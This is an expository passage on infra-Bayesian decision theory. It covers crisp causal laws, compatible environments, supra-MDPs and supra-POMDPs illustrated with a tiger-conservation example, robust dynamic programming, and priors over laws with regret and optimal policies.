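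In ordinary probability, a *kernel* from X to Y assigns a probability distribution over Y to each point of X, as an image classifier assigns each image a distribution over labels. A *crisp infrakernel* from X to Y is a continuous map that assigns a credal set over Y to each point of X. Suppose X consists of three people and Y of the numbers 0, 1 and 2, the number of cats each person might own. If we know that William has two cats, his set contains only the distribution that gives 2 a probability of one. If we know that Carl doesn't have two, his set contains every distribution that gives 2 a probability of zero. If we know nothing about Amalie's cats, her set contains every distribution over the three numbers. A crisp causal law is a crisp infrakernel from policies to destinies, but not every such infrakernel is a law.

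### From one environment to all of them

If E contains only μ, then Λ_E(π) contains only μ^π, so the law is equivalent to the environment μ. Every hypothesis available to a Bayesian agent is therefore also available to an infra-Bayesian one.

At the other extreme, if E contains every environment, then Λ_E(π) contains every distribution over destinies in which the agent acts as π prescribes. For any such distribution P, we can define an environment that gives each observation the same conditional probability as P does, given the history and action. After histories that never occur under P, the environment's probabilities can be arbitrary. This environment and π together produce P.

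A law that permits every environment gives no information about the world. If losses depend only on observations, every policy has the same worst case under this law, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. It may still have a preference if losses also depend on its actions. For example, a bird that dislikes pulling a heavy lever to get seeds would leave it alone, since the seeds might not arrive even if it pulled.

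Useful laws lie between these extremes. For the string in which every second bit is 0, let E be the set of all environments that produce a 0 at every second step, whatever they do in between. E has a short description, although it is enormous and includes environments that no computer could simulate. A Bayesian agent could not have a hypothesis of this kind, because it places no constraint on the other bits.

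An environment μ is *compatible* with a law Λ if μ^π lies in Λ(π) for every policy π. If the true environment μ is compatible with Λ, the expected loss of any policy π in μ is at most its worst-case expected loss under Λ, because the worst case is taken over all distributions in Λ(π), including μ^π. This guarantee holds even if the agent doesn't know which compatible environment is the true one.

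Enlarging E makes the law compatible with more environments, so the law is more likely to hold. Enlarging E also enlarges the credal sets, so the worst cases, and the guarantees based on them, can only get worse or stay the same.

### What "causal" excludes

Some maps from policies to credal sets are not laws, even though each credal set in them is ordinary on its own. For example, suppose one policy always plays a, and another plays a on the first step and b on every later step. Suppose also that a map assigns the first policy only distributions in which the first observation is certainly 0, and the second policy only distributions in which it is certainly 1. The first observation would then reveal which action the agent will take on the second step. No environment can produce this, because both policies play a first, and an environment assigns a single probability to observing 0 after a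 first action of a.

More generally, if two policies choose the same actions after all histories shorter than n steps, a law must give them the same possibilities for the first n steps. In the formula for μ^π, the probability of a history of length n doesn't depend on the policy's choices after step n, so each environment in E gives the two policies the same distribution over histories of length n. Taking mixtures and limits preserves this.

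Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box based on a forecast of the agent's later choice, breaks this rule if we write the problem directly as a map from policies to outcomes.

Agreement up to a given step is necessary for a map to be a law, but not sufficient. Suppose the first observation is a fair coin toss, and consider two policies that start with a and play a again after observing 0. After observing 1, one plays a and the other plays b. A map could make the second observation after "a, 0, a" certainly 0 for the policy that plays a after observing 1, and certainly 1 for the other. The map gives both policies the same distribution over the first step, so it passes the test for n = 1. The test doesn't apply for larger n because the policies differ from step two on. The map still isn't a law, because when the coin shows 0, the next observation depends on what the agent *would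 have done* if it had shown 1. An environment gives the history "a, 0, a, 0" the same probability under every policy that would choose its actions. Under a law, the range of probabilities for a history must also be the same for all these policies.

The word "causal" does not exclude environments containing other people who study the agent's past behaviour and try to predict its next move. Omega's skill at predicting Ingrid also caused no difficulty, because her credal set did not specify which question Omega would choose.

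### Environments that a law cannot tell apart

The compatible environments always include the members of E, and usually many others. If μ₁ and μ₂ are compatible with a law Λ, so is any Bayes mixture of them, because under every policy π the mixture's distribution over destinies is a weighted average of μ₁^π and μ₂^π, and Λ(π) is convex. Limits of compatible environments are also compatible, because each Λ(π) is closed.

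A law can have compatible environments other than the mixtures and limits of the members of E. For example, let the actions be a and b and the observations 0 and 1, and let E contain two environments, "always 0" and "always 1". Under any policy, the law allows a string of zeros, a string of ones, and lotteries between the two.

Suppose the *first* action determines every observation. If it is a, all observations are 0, and if it is b, they are all 1. A deterministic policy has a fixed first action, so it leads to either all zeros or all ones. The law allows both, so the environment is compatible with it. But the environment isn't a mixture of "always 0" and "always 1", because a mixture that gives "always 0" weight w produces 0 with probability w after either action, and w would have to be 1 for a and 0 for b.

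An environment whose output depended on every action, not just the first, would not be compatible if it produced 0 after each a and 1 after each b. Under a policy that alternates between the actions, it would produce the string 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which the law doesn't allow.

In this example, a compatible environment is determined by p, the probability of observing 0 after a first action a, and q, the probability of observing 0 after a first action b. The first observation then repeats forever, and behaviour after histories of probability zero makes no difference. The compatible environments fill the whole square of pairs (p, q), while mixtures of the members of E form only its diagonal, where p = q.

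Another set generates the same law. Let "match" be the environment where every observation is 0 if the first action is a and 1 if it is b, and let "mismatch" be the environment with these observations swapped. Their mixtures form the other diagonal, where p + q = 1, and each policy still gets all lotteries between a string of zeros and a string of ones. The two generating sets differ in whether the agent's action affects the observations. They generate the same law because a law contains the possibilities for each policy separately and doesn't record how the outcome under one action relates to the outcome another action would have had.

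Similarly, in ordinary probability theory, a fair lottery between "always 0" and "always 1" is the same environment as a fair lottery between "match" and "mismatch". In both lotteries, the first observation is a fair coin toss after either action, and an agent that can take only one first action cannot find out what it would have observed after the other.

The set of compatible environments can be larger than the closed convex hull of E, as the square shows. A proof that assumes the two sets are equal can still reach the right conclusion about the law, because by the definition of compatibility, every distribution the extra environments produce under π is already in Λ(π).

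Every distribution P in Λ(π) is also produced by some environment compatible with the law. P is a limit of distributions m₁^π, m₂^π, …, where each mₖ is a finite mixture of members of E. An environment consists of countably many distributions over the finite set O, one for each history and action, so some subsequence of m₁, m₂, … converges for every history and action. The limit m is an environment, it is compatible with the law, and m^π = P. So the set of all compatible environments generates Λ, and it is the largest set that does.

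It also follows that a map from policies to credal sets is a law exactly when the environments compatible with it together produce every distribution in each of its credal sets. The map whose first observation reveals the second action is not a law, because no environment is compatible with it.

### Deterministic policies and random number generators

The two generating sets gave the same law partly because policies are deterministic. To see what happens otherwise, suppose that the agent cares only about the first step (γ = 0) and loses 1 if it plays a and sees 0, or plays b and sees 1. Its expected losses are:

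| Environment | Plays a | Plays b | Tosses a fair coin between a and b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Match | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mismatch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the set "always 0, always 1", both pure actions have a worst case of 1, and tossing the coin has a worst case of 1/2. For the set "match, mismatch", both pure actions and the coin toss have a worst case of 1. A law defined on deterministic policies contains only the information in the columns for the pure actions, where the two sets have the same worst cases.

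In the classical theory, an agent loses nothing by using only deterministic policies, since some deterministic policy is always optimal. With credal sets the restriction can matter, as it did for the people in Ellsberg's example, who could toss a coin to choose a colour. The theory still keeps policies deterministic because a stochastic policy presupposes a private source of perfect randomness. An agent's random numbers come from a physical device or program that is part of the world, so a predictor may be able to foresee its output, or somebody may have tampered with it.

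The theory therefore moves the randomness into the environment. Instead of an action, the agent chooses a distribution d over actions and hands it to a random number generator. The new set of actions is thus the set of all distributions over A. The generator picks an action a, the world responds with an observation o, and the agent observes the pair (a, o). The new set of observations is A × O. If the generator is honest and the original environment is μ, the pair has probability

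d(a) · μ(o | h, a),

where h is the history of the actions that the generator picked and the observations that followed. A deterministic policy in the new setting can do everything that a stochastic policy could do in the old one. The new set of actions is infinite, but it is compact, which is usually enough for the theory. If the agent has only a few dice or coins to choose from, the set stays finite.

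The generator's defects are now part of the hypothesis, like any other property of the environment. In the earlier example with the set "always 0, always 1", suppose the agent has a third action, "toss the coin". If the coin is fair in every environment in E, tossing it has a worst-case loss of 1/2. If E also contains environments in which the coin picks a with any probability from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst-case loss is 0.6. This happens when the coin picks a with probability 0.6 and the observations are all 0, or picks b with probability 0.6 and they are all 1. If E also contains environments in which the outcome of the toss is fixed in advance, the worst-case loss is 1, so tossing the coin is no better than choosing a or b directly.

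The new action also separates the sets that had generated the same law. Tossing a fair coin has a worst-case loss of 1/2 under one law and 1 under the other. Whether the outcomes under a and b are linked now affects what the agent observes when it tosses the coin, so the law reflects it.

A deterministic policy determines its own earlier actions, so it only needs to specify actions for histories it could reach. For example, a policy that starts with action a does not need to specify what to do after starting with b. Two rules that differ only after unreachable histories produce the same μ^π for every environment μ and count as the same policy.

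### Why small changes of policy have small effects

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* notes that an infinite time horizon is arguably the more realistic assumption for an agent in an open world. With an infinite horizon, there are infinitely many policies, and two of them can agree for a million steps before they differ. Laws are *continuous*, meaning that if two policies agree for a long time, their credal sets are close together.

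Making this precise requires a distance for each kind of object. Two destinies that first differ at step n are at distance 2⁻ⁿ, though any other base above 1 would do. The distance between two distributions over destinies is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. The distance between two credal sets, called the *Hausdorff distance*, is the smallest ε such that every member of each set is within ε of some member of the other.

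The distance between distributions can't be the one in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. A destiny records the agent's actions, so if one policy is certain to play a on step one million and another is certain not to, the event "the agent plays a on step one million" has probability 1 under the first and 0 under the second. The distance between them would then be the maximum, however long the policies had agreed before that step.

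With the right distance, the proof is short. Suppose π and π′ choose the same actions after all histories shorter than n steps. Every environment μ in E then gives them the same distribution over the first n steps. Turning μ^π into μ^π′ therefore only requires moving probability between destinies that share their first n steps. These destinies are at most 2⁻ⁿ apart, so μ^π and μ^π′ are too. The bound is the same for every μ, which matters because E may be infinite. It also holds for mixtures, since the probability for each component can be moved separately, and then for limits. Hence Λ(π) and Λ(π′) are within 2⁻ⁿ of each other.

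Destinies that share their first n steps can differ in total loss by at most (1 − γ)(γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + …) = γⁿ. So under any law, the worst-case expected losses of two policies that agree for the first n steps differ by at most γⁿ. With γ = 0.9 and n = 50, the bound is about 0.005.

When A and O are finite, continuity ensures that every law has a best policy, one with the lowest worst-case expected loss. The proof uses the same compactness argument as for a single environment. Without a best policy, regret against a law would compare a policy's loss with a bound that no policy reaches.

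Maps that are not continuous can fail in this way. Suppose the first observation is bad, giving a loss of 1 on that step, exactly when the agent's policy will never play b. Playing b also gives a loss of 1 on the step when it is played, and there are no other losses. A policy that waits n steps and then plays b once has a total loss of (1 − γ)γⁿ. Waiting longer always lowers the loss, but an agent that waits forever gets the bad first observation and loses 1 − γ. For any γ above 0 there is no best policy. This map isn't a law because the first observation depends on what the policy does arbitrarily far in the future.

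## Building laws from decision processes with set-valued transitions

The set of environments that generates a useful law is often infinite, and some of its members may be impossible to compute, so we can't write down the law by listing them. But reinforcement learning has a compact notation for a single environment, and we can extend it to laws by replacing its probabilities with credal sets.

### Transitions with sets of probabilities

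A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes an environment by a set S of states, an initial state s₀ and a set A of actions. Each state s and action a have a loss L(s, a) between 0 and 1 and a distribution T(s, a) over the next state. At each step the agent observes the current state s, takes an action a and incurs the loss L(s, a). The environment then samples the next state from T(s, a). "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action.

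In a *supra-MDP*, T(s, a) is a credal set over the next state. The next state comes from some distribution in the set, and the model leaves open which one. ("Supra" refers to the supremum, the highest expected loss. With rewards, the corresponding prefix is "infra", for the infimum.)

As a toy example, a conservation group looks after a local population of Sumatran tigers, which is either extant or extinct. Each year the group can manage the population with anti-poaching measures or do nothing. Management keeps poaching low, which makes the chance of extinction fairly predictable. Without management, the chance depends on how well the subpopulations are connected, which is hard to measure and changes with conditions such as the amount of prey. The group believes that connectivity stays between 25% and 50%, and estimates the chance of extinction at 0.2 if connectivity is 25% and 0.08 if it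 is 50%.

| Current state | Action | Probability of being extinct next year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extant | Manage | 0.06 |
| Extant | Do nothing | Anything from 0.08 to 0.2 |
| Extinct | Either | 1 |

Suppose that managing a living population adds 0.1 to the loss, that each year in which the tigers are extinct adds 1, and that the group has one decision left before a final count. Managing has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.06 = 0.16. Doing nothing has a worst-case expected loss of 0.2, so a group following the worst-case rule would manage the population. A group that replaced the interval with its midpoint, 0.14, would do nothing.

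The worst-case rule minimises the largest expected loss. A group that mainly wanted to avoid a large gap between the expected loss of its choice and that of the better option would instead do nothing. If the true probability is 0.08, managing has an expected loss 0.08 higher than doing nothing, but if it is 0.2, doing nothing has an expected loss only 0.04 higher than managing.

### Copolicies

A supra-MDP restricts every transition, but it becomes an environment only when a rule called a *copolicy* selects a distribution from each set. After every history h and action a, a copolicy σ gives a distribution σ(h, a) in T(s, a), where s is the state at the end of h. If the agent's observations are the states themselves, σ maps each history and action to a distribution over the next observation, so it is an environment. The set of all copolicies therefore generates a crisp causal law. An ordinary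 MDP has only one copolicy, so its law is equivalent to a single environment.

The set T(s, a) depends only on the current state and action, but a copolicy can depend on the whole history. For example, one copolicy for the tigers sets the probability of extinction at 0.08 in the first year without management and 0.2 in every later one, perhaps because poachers take a year to notice that the patrols have stopped. This environment isn't Markov, because the probability changes while the state ("extant") and action stay the same. It is still compatible with the law, as are environments in which the probability changes in an uncomputable way. As in the earlier example with μ₁ and μ₂, a law built only from environments with a fixed probability would be narrower.

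The states don't have to be the observations, as long as the agent can work out the current state from its history. For example, the law "every second bit is 0" needs only three states: "free bit, came up 0", "free bit, came up 1" and "fixed bit". The process starts in "fixed bit", where the credal set contains every distribution over the two free states. It returns from either free state to "fixed bit" with certainty and outputs 0. The agent can't tell the state from a single 0, but it always knows the state if it counts the bits. The copolicies of this process are all the environments that produce 0 at every second step, including the uncomputable ones.

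### Merging states

Supra-MDPs also arise when an agent ignores details of a larger process. Suppose the tigers actually follow an ordinary MDP with three states, with these probabilities in years without management:

| From | To connected | To fragmented | To extinct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connected | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Fragmented | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Extinct | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With management, the chance of extinction is 0.06 from either living state. The group cannot tell "connected" from "fragmented", so it merges them into "extant". In general, let c be the map from the detailed states to the coarse ones. The transitions from a coarse state s̃ are

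T̃(s̃, a) = c₍∗₎(the closed convex hull of all T(s, a) with c(s) = s̃),

where c₍∗₎ adds up the probabilities of detailed states that become the same coarse state. Here the hull is the line segment between the first two rows of the table. After adding up the two living columns, one end of the segment gives extinction a probability of 0.08 and the other gives it 0.2. This is the interval of the original supra-MDP.

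No single probability can replace the interval, because the chance of extinction changes from year to year while the coarse state stays the same. If the population starts out connected, the chance of extinction in the first year is 0.08. If it survives, it is still connected with probability 0.69/0.92 = 0.75, so the chance in the second year is 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.11. In the third year it is about 0.13, and it keeps rising towards 0.2. An average such as 0.14 overstates the risk at first and understates it later, so a loss calculated from it is in general neither an upper nor a lower bound.

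The worst-case expected loss for the supra-MDP is also an upper bound on the full process's expected loss under any policy based on coarse states. Given any history of coarse states and actions, the detailed state has some probability distribution, so the distribution of the next coarse state is a weighted average of the merged rows. A convex set that contains those rows also contains all such averages, so the full process, as it appears to the group, is one of the copolicies. The bound assumes that merged states have equal losses. If their losses differ, the bound still holds when the coarse state is assigned the highest one.

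In *RAAM*, Petrik and Subramanian proved the corresponding result for rewards, that the robust return of a merged process is a lower bound on the true return. They also bounded the resulting policy's loss relative to the best policy that takes the same action in all merged states. If ε is the smallest error with which one value per coarse state can approximate the optimal values of the detailed states, the policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in total discounted reward. The usual method, which gives the merged states fixed weights, has a bound of 4γε/(1 − γ)², and neither bound can be improved in general. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 100. For ε = 0.01, the robust bound is 2, while the usual bound is 396 and so guarantees nothing.

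Merging loses precision in several ways. In the detailed process, a fragmented population stays fragmented, so the danger never falls again in years without management, whereas the supra-MDP lets the danger move back and forth between 0.08 and 0.2. The supra-MDP's guarantees are also looser. A population that starts out connected and receives no management for three years goes extinct with probability 0.29, while the coarse bound is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. Finally, with one decision left, a group that could see the detailed state would manage the population only if it were fragmented, but the coarse policy manages it either way.

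*Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) set a precedent for this method by using upper and lower bounds on transition probabilities to represent the variation among merged states. The convex hull is at least as precise as these bounds, and with three or more coarse states it can exclude combinations of probabilities that separate intervals allow. But if the merged states behave too differently, even the hull may allow almost any transition probabilities. Whether the real world has coarse descriptions that remain informative is a separate question.

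### Planning backwards

For a finite number of steps, an agent can find the best policy by starting at the end. Let V_n(s) be the lowest worst-case expected loss from step n onwards, starting in state s, without discounting. At the last step N it is the smallest loss available, V_N(s) = min over a of L(s, a). For the earlier steps,

V_n(s) = min over a of [ L(s, a) + max over θ in T(s, a) of E_{s′∼θ}[V_{n+1}(s′)] ].

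The best action in state s at step n is the one that achieves the minimum. It depends only on the state and the step, so the agent can ignore the rest of the history. Nilim and El Ghaoui give this recursion for costs in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Iyengar (2002) proves the version for rewards, with the maximum and minimum exchanged, in *Robust dynamic programming*.

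For the tigers, the final values are 1 for "extinct" and 0 for "extant". One step earlier they are 2 and 0.16, because an extinct population costs 1 in each of the two years. Two steps before the end, managing a living population has a worst-case loss of

0.1 + 0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × 0.16 ≈ 0.37,

and doing nothing has one of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.16 ≈ 0.53. The worst-case rule recommends managing in both years. A group that used the midpoint 0.14 would now also manage in the earlier year, since it would compare 0.35 with 0.40, and would stop only in the last one. The two groups agree when extinction has longer to do damage.

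The recursion has to include the immediate loss L(s, a) at every step. Otherwise it would compare only the consequences, 0.06 against 0.2, and managing the tigers would come out better however large its immediate loss.

The recursion takes a separate maximum at every step, which is correct only if choosing a distribution now doesn't restrict the choices later. Iyengar calls this property *rectangularity*. The copolicies of a supra-MDP have it because a copolicy may pick any permitted distribution after any history. It fails for the set of environments with a fixed but unknown extinction probability p. Suppose the group does nothing, and the loss is 1 if the tigers die out in the second year and 0 otherwise. The recursion would combine p = 0.08 in the first year with p = 0.2 in the second and give a worst-case expected loss of 0.92 × 0.2 = 0.184. With a fixed p, the expected loss is (1 − p)p,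 which is at most 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

The extra computation comes from finding the worst distribution in each set. If the set is the convex hull of K distributions, as it is after merging finitely many states of an ordinary MDP, one of the K is always worst, so the agent only needs to compare those K. This multiplies the work by at most about K.

### Discounting and stationary policies

With an infinite horizon there is no last step to start from. For the discounted loss L_γ, the lowest worst-case loss v(s) from each state instead satisfies

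v(s) = min over a of [ (1 − γ)L(s, a) + γ · max over θ in T(s, a) of E_{s′∼θ}[v(s′)] ].

The equation has exactly one solution. If we put two guesses for v into the right-hand side, the results differ by at most γ times the largest difference between the guesses, so repeating the calculation from any starting guess converges to this solution. When S and A are finite, choosing an action that achieves the minimum in each state gives an optimal policy. This policy is *stationary*, meaning that it depends only on the current state.

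Another argument for this result starts with any optimal policy. Replacing the part of the policy after step n with one that is optimal for the state reached cannot increase the worst-case loss. Doing this at every step leads to a stationary policy in the limit.

For the tigers, v(extinct) = 1. With γ = 0.9, the worst-case loss for a living population is 0.42 if it is always managed and 0.64 if it is never managed, so managing is optimal. With γ = 0.3, the losses are 0.12 and 0.08, so never managing is better, because the cost of managing comes a year before its benefit.

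Nilim and El Ghaoui also show that, with discounting and an infinite horizon, the optimal worst-case loss is the same whether the unknown transition probabilities are fixed or can change over time. When the agent returns to a state, it faces the same future as before, so the distribution that was worst the first time is worst again. A fixed choice of distributions can therefore cause as much loss as a changing one. This can fail with a finite horizon, because a different distribution may become worst when fewer steps remain, but under discounting the gap between the two losses vanishes as the horizon grows.

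A stationary policy doesn't learn. Like Ingrid with her single credal set, an agent whose only hypothesis is a supra-MDP has no reason to find out whether the probabilities are better than the worst case.

### A game against nature

The maximum in these equations can be read as an opponent's move. In each state, the agent picks an action a. Its opponent, called "nature" or, after Murphy's law, "Murphy", observes a and picks a distribution θ from T(s, a). A draw from θ determines the next state. The agent loses L(s, a) and nature gains the same amount, so this is a *zero-sum stochastic game*. A copolicy is a strategy for nature. Nature's best move takes into account all future losses, not only the next one.

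The agent sees the new state but not the distribution that nature chose. This matters when the agent has to learn the rules of the game while playing. Regret bounds for learning such games also apply to supra-MDPs that restart at fixed intervals.

Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that the value of the game is the same whether the agent or nature commits to a strategy first. Tossing a coin to choose between actions doesn't help the agent either. A coin toss helped with Ellsberg's unknown urn because both bets depended on the same ball, so any composition that was bad for red was good for black.

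In a supra-MDP, nature chooses the outcome probabilities for each action separately. Suppose "bet on red" and "bet on black" each win with a probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the agent tosses a fair coin to decide between them. Nature can then choose 0.4 for whichever bet the agent makes. To preserve the constraint that the two probabilities sum to 1, the modeller has to include "toss the coin" as a third action, which wins with probability exactly 1/2.

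### Hidden states

In the example so far, the conservationists always know whether any tigers are left. In the original model by Chadès and co-authors, which *Partial observability and management of ecological systems* lists among its examples, they can also survey the area. Surveying is useful only if the state is not always visible.

A *partially observable* supra-MDP, or supra-POMDP, has the same kind of set-valued transitions but adds a set O of observations and a map B from states to observations. In state s, the agent sees only B(s). B can be deterministic because a random observation can be part of the state. A supra-POMDP also has a credal set Θ₀ over initial states, since the agent may not know where it starts.

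Every supra-POMDP defines a crisp causal law. A copolicy selects an initial distribution from Θ₀ and then, after each history of hidden states and actions, a distribution from T(s, a). Fixing these choices gives an ordinary process with hidden states. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the next observation after each history of actions and observations, so the copolicy determines an environment. The environments obtained from all copolicies generate the law.

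Every crisp causal law also comes from a supra-POMDP. Given a law Λ, let E be the set of all environments compatible with it. A hidden state is a pair (μ, h), made up of an environment μ in E and the history h so far, and the agent observes only the latest observation in h. The process runs as follows:

1. The initial state is (μ, empty history) for some μ in E. The credal set Θ₀ contains every distribution over these states.
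2. After an action a in state (μ, h), the process draws an observation o from μ(· | h, a).
3. The new state is (μ, h followed by a and o).

Only the first step involves Knightian uncertainty. The transitions are ordinary probabilities, so a copolicy chooses only a probability distribution over E, and the resulting environment is a mixture of compatible environments. Such mixtures are also compatible, so the process recovers exactly Λ.

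This construction shows that supra-POMDPs can express every law, but it doesn't make the law any shorter to write down, because the hidden state contains an entire environment. Some laws do have compact supra-POMDPs. In the earlier example with two environments, the probability of o₀ after a₀ was either 1/12 forever or 1 forever. A supra-POMDP for this law only has to store the latest observation and which of the two environments applies, and Θ₀ contains all lotteries between the two.

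No supra-MDP generates that law, even if its states record the whole visible history. Such a supra-MDP would have to allow o₀ to have probability 1 at the first step and probability 1/12 after o₀ has appeared. By rectangularity, nature could choose both, and then exactly one of the first two observations would be o₀ with probability 11/12, while the law allows at most 22/144.

Researchers outside infra-Bayesianism have arrived at a similar construction. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) studies sets of ordinary partially observable processes and treats each such set as a special case of a single process with a set of initial beliefs. It places these sets between ordinary partially observable processes and games in which only one player has incomplete information.

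### Robust control with and without a central model

A supra-MDP with ordinary observable states has the same mathematical form as a *robust MDP*, which operations researchers have studied for decades. The two differ mainly in where the sets come from and what the agent has to learn.

Nilim and El Ghaoui, like Iyengar, start from a process whose fixed transition probabilities are estimated from data. Because the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in these estimates, they surround each estimated distribution p̂ with a confidence region, such as all p whose relative entropy D(p‖p̂) = Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/p̂(s′)) is at most some threshold. With more data, the threshold falls and the region shrinks towards a single distribution. They let the distribution vary from step to step mostly for convenience, because the finite-horizon problem with fixed unknown probabilities seems hard to solve.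 Iyengar warns that letting it vary isn't always appropriate.

In a supra-MDP the variation may be real. The interval from 0.08 to 0.2 remains the right description of the merged state however many tiger populations the group observes, because the populations in it do differ. Nilim and El Ghaoui's objection that intervals and convex hulls of a few distributions can represent statistical error very poorly and lead to overcautious policies is sound for sets meant to describe estimation error. After states are merged, though, the convex hull contains exactly the averages that the merged rows can produce, and the excess caution comes from letting nature choose freely among them at every step.

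Appel and Kosoy describe two assumptions common in reinforcement learning with robust MDPs: each set is a ball around a central distribution, and the agent trains on the process made up of these centres. The centre is typically a simulator, and the ball covers the ways reality may differ from it. This requires an accurate simulator that the agent can learn without misspecification. Appel and Kosoy drop both assumptions, so the sets can have any convex shape and the agent learns from the real environment.

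One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the movement of objects fairly well, but people's behaviour can be described only by a set of distributions, and it may depend on how the robot has treated them. There is no obvious central model of the people, and the robot will not know at first which sets are correct. It therefore needs several candidate laws and a way to choose a policy while it is uncertain which law is correct.

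## A prior over laws: choosing a policy, regret and learnability

An agent with several candidate laws can treat them much as a Bayesian treats environments. It gives each law a probability, computes each policy's worst-case expected loss under each law, and picks the policy with the lowest average loss, weighted by these probabilities. The rest of the Bayesian framework carries over, with worst-case expected losses in place of expected losses.

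### The Bayesian notions and their counterparts

Under a single law Λ, the *minimax rule* picks the policy π with the lowest worst-case expected loss, written E_{Λ(π)}[L_γ].

The agent could instead, for example, judge each policy by its best case. Kosoy prefers the worst case because it gives a guarantee that holds in every environment compatible with Λ, which the best case does not. Another rule is to minimise the largest regret over the environments in the set. An agent following it would have left the tigers unmanaged in the one-decision example. Kosoy notes that this rule reduces to minimax if hypotheses may depend on the loss function. One way to make this reduction is to subtract from the loss in each environment the lowest expected loss that any policy achieves there.

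For a prior ζ over laws Λ₁, Λ₂, …, the counterparts are:

| Notion | With environments | With laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothesis | Environment μ, with a distribution μ^π for each policy | Law Λ, with a credal set Λ(π) for each policy |
| Loss of a policy | E[L_γ under μ^π] | E_{Λ(π)}[L_γ] |
| Prior | Probabilities ζ(μᵢ) with sum 1 | Probabilities ζ(Λᵢ) with sum 1 |
| Regret | E[L_γ under μ^π] − min over π′ of E[L_γ under μ^π′] | E_{Λ(π)}[L_γ] − min over π′ of E_{Λ(π′)}[L_γ] |
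| Average regret | *Bayesian regret*: Σᵢ ζ(μᵢ) · Reg(π, μᵢ, γ) | *Infra-Bayes regret*: Σᵢ ζ(Λᵢ) · Reg(π, Λᵢ, γ) |
| Optimal policy | *Bayes-optimal*: minimises Σᵢ ζ(μᵢ) · E[L_γ under μᵢ^π] | *Infra-Bayes-optimal*: minimises Σᵢ ζ(Λᵢ) · E_{Λᵢ(π)}[L_γ] |
| Learnable class | Some family π_γ has Reg(π_γ, μ, γ) → 0 as γ → 1 for every μ in the class | Some family π_γ has Reg(π_γ, Λ, γ) → 0 as γ → 1 for every Λ in the class |

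If each law contains only one environment, the two columns agree. As in the classical case, the optimal policies are exactly those with the lowest average regret.

A single environment can be compatible with several laws, such as "every second bit is 0" and "every fourth bit is 0", so the laws in a prior needn't be mutually exclusive.

### Two arms and two laws

Suppose an agent must choose between two arms, a and b, and pull one of them once. The pull gives a loss of either 0 or 1. Under law 1, the probability that arm a gives a loss of 1 is in [0.2, 0.4]. Under law 2, it is in [0.1, 0.9]. Arm b gives a loss of 1 with probability 0.5 under both laws.

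If law 1 has prior probability p, the average worst-case loss of arm a is

0.4p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.5p,

and that of arm b is 0.5. The agent picks a when 0.9 − 0.5p < 0.5, which means p > 0.8. At p = 1/2 it picks b:

| Arm | Worst case, law 1 | Worst case, law 2 | Average | Regret, law 1 | Regret, law 2 | Infra-Bayes regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
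| b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |

Arm b is the optimal choice and still has an infra-Bayes regret of 0.05, which is how much the agent would gain on average from knowing the law before it chose. If it knew the law, it would pull a under law 1 and b under law 2, with an average worst case of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45.

Suppose the agent pools the two laws into one set of environments and drops the prior. The interval of law 1 lies inside that of law 2, so the pooled interval for arm a is [0.1, 0.9] and its worst case is 0.9. The agent picks b, however confident it was in law 1. With p = 0.99, the agent with the prior would have picked a, whose average worst case is 0.405.

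### A prior over laws is itself a law

Just as a Bayes mixture of environments is itself an environment, a prior ζ over laws Λᵢ amounts to a single *mixed law*, written Λ_ζ. Let Eᵢ be a set of environments that generates Λᵢ. Each choice of one environment μᵢ from every Eᵢ gives a Bayes mixture with weights ζ(Λᵢ), and the set of all these mixtures generates Λ_ζ.

We can picture this as a game in which a lottery first draws a law according to ζ, and nature then picks an environment from that law's set. Nature's choice under one law places no restriction on its choice under another. The worst mixture for a policy therefore combines the worst environments from all the sets, and

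E_{Λ_ζ(π)}[L_γ] = Σᵢ ζ(Λᵢ) · E_{Λᵢ(π)}[L_γ].

So an infra-Bayes-optimal policy for ζ is a minimax policy for Λ_ζ.

In the two-arm example, nature picks x from [0.2, 0.4] and y from [0.1, 0.9], and arm a loses with probability px + (1 − p)y, which ranges from 0.1 + 0.1p to 0.9 − 0.5p. At p = 1/2 the interval is [0.15, 0.65], narrower than the pooled interval because nature can no longer put all the weight on law 2.

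The mixed law also shows why learning from observations is more complicated here than for a Bayesian. Suppose arm a has just lost and p was 1/2. Bayes' rule gives law 1 a posterior probability of x/(x + y), which is 0.8 if x = 0.4 and y = 0.1, but only about 0.18 if x = 0.2 and y = 0.9. Law 1 therefore has no single posterior, so updating needs a different rule.

Infra-Bayes regret depends on how the prior divides the possibilities into laws. If the mixed law were the agent's only hypothesis, the regret of arm b at p = 1/2 would be 0 instead of 0.05. The optimal policy would stay the same, since it depends only on Λ_ζ. The notion of an optimal policy therefore makes sense even for a prior whose laws no agent could learn together.

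### Why an optimal policy exists

The mixed law is a crisp causal law, so it has an optimal policy by continuity and compactness. Continuity holds because, as shown earlier, the worst-case expected losses of two policies that agree for the first n steps differ by at most γⁿ.

We can build an optimal policy from a sequence of policies whose worst-case losses approach the lowest possible value. There are finitely many actions, so infinitely many of these policies share the same first action. Among those, infinitely many also agree on the action after each history of length one, because there are finitely many such histories. Continuing in this way defines a limit policy that, for every n, agrees with infinitely many policies in the sequence for the first n steps. Its worst-case loss is within γⁿ of theirs. This gap vanishes as n grows, so the limit policy attains the lowest value.

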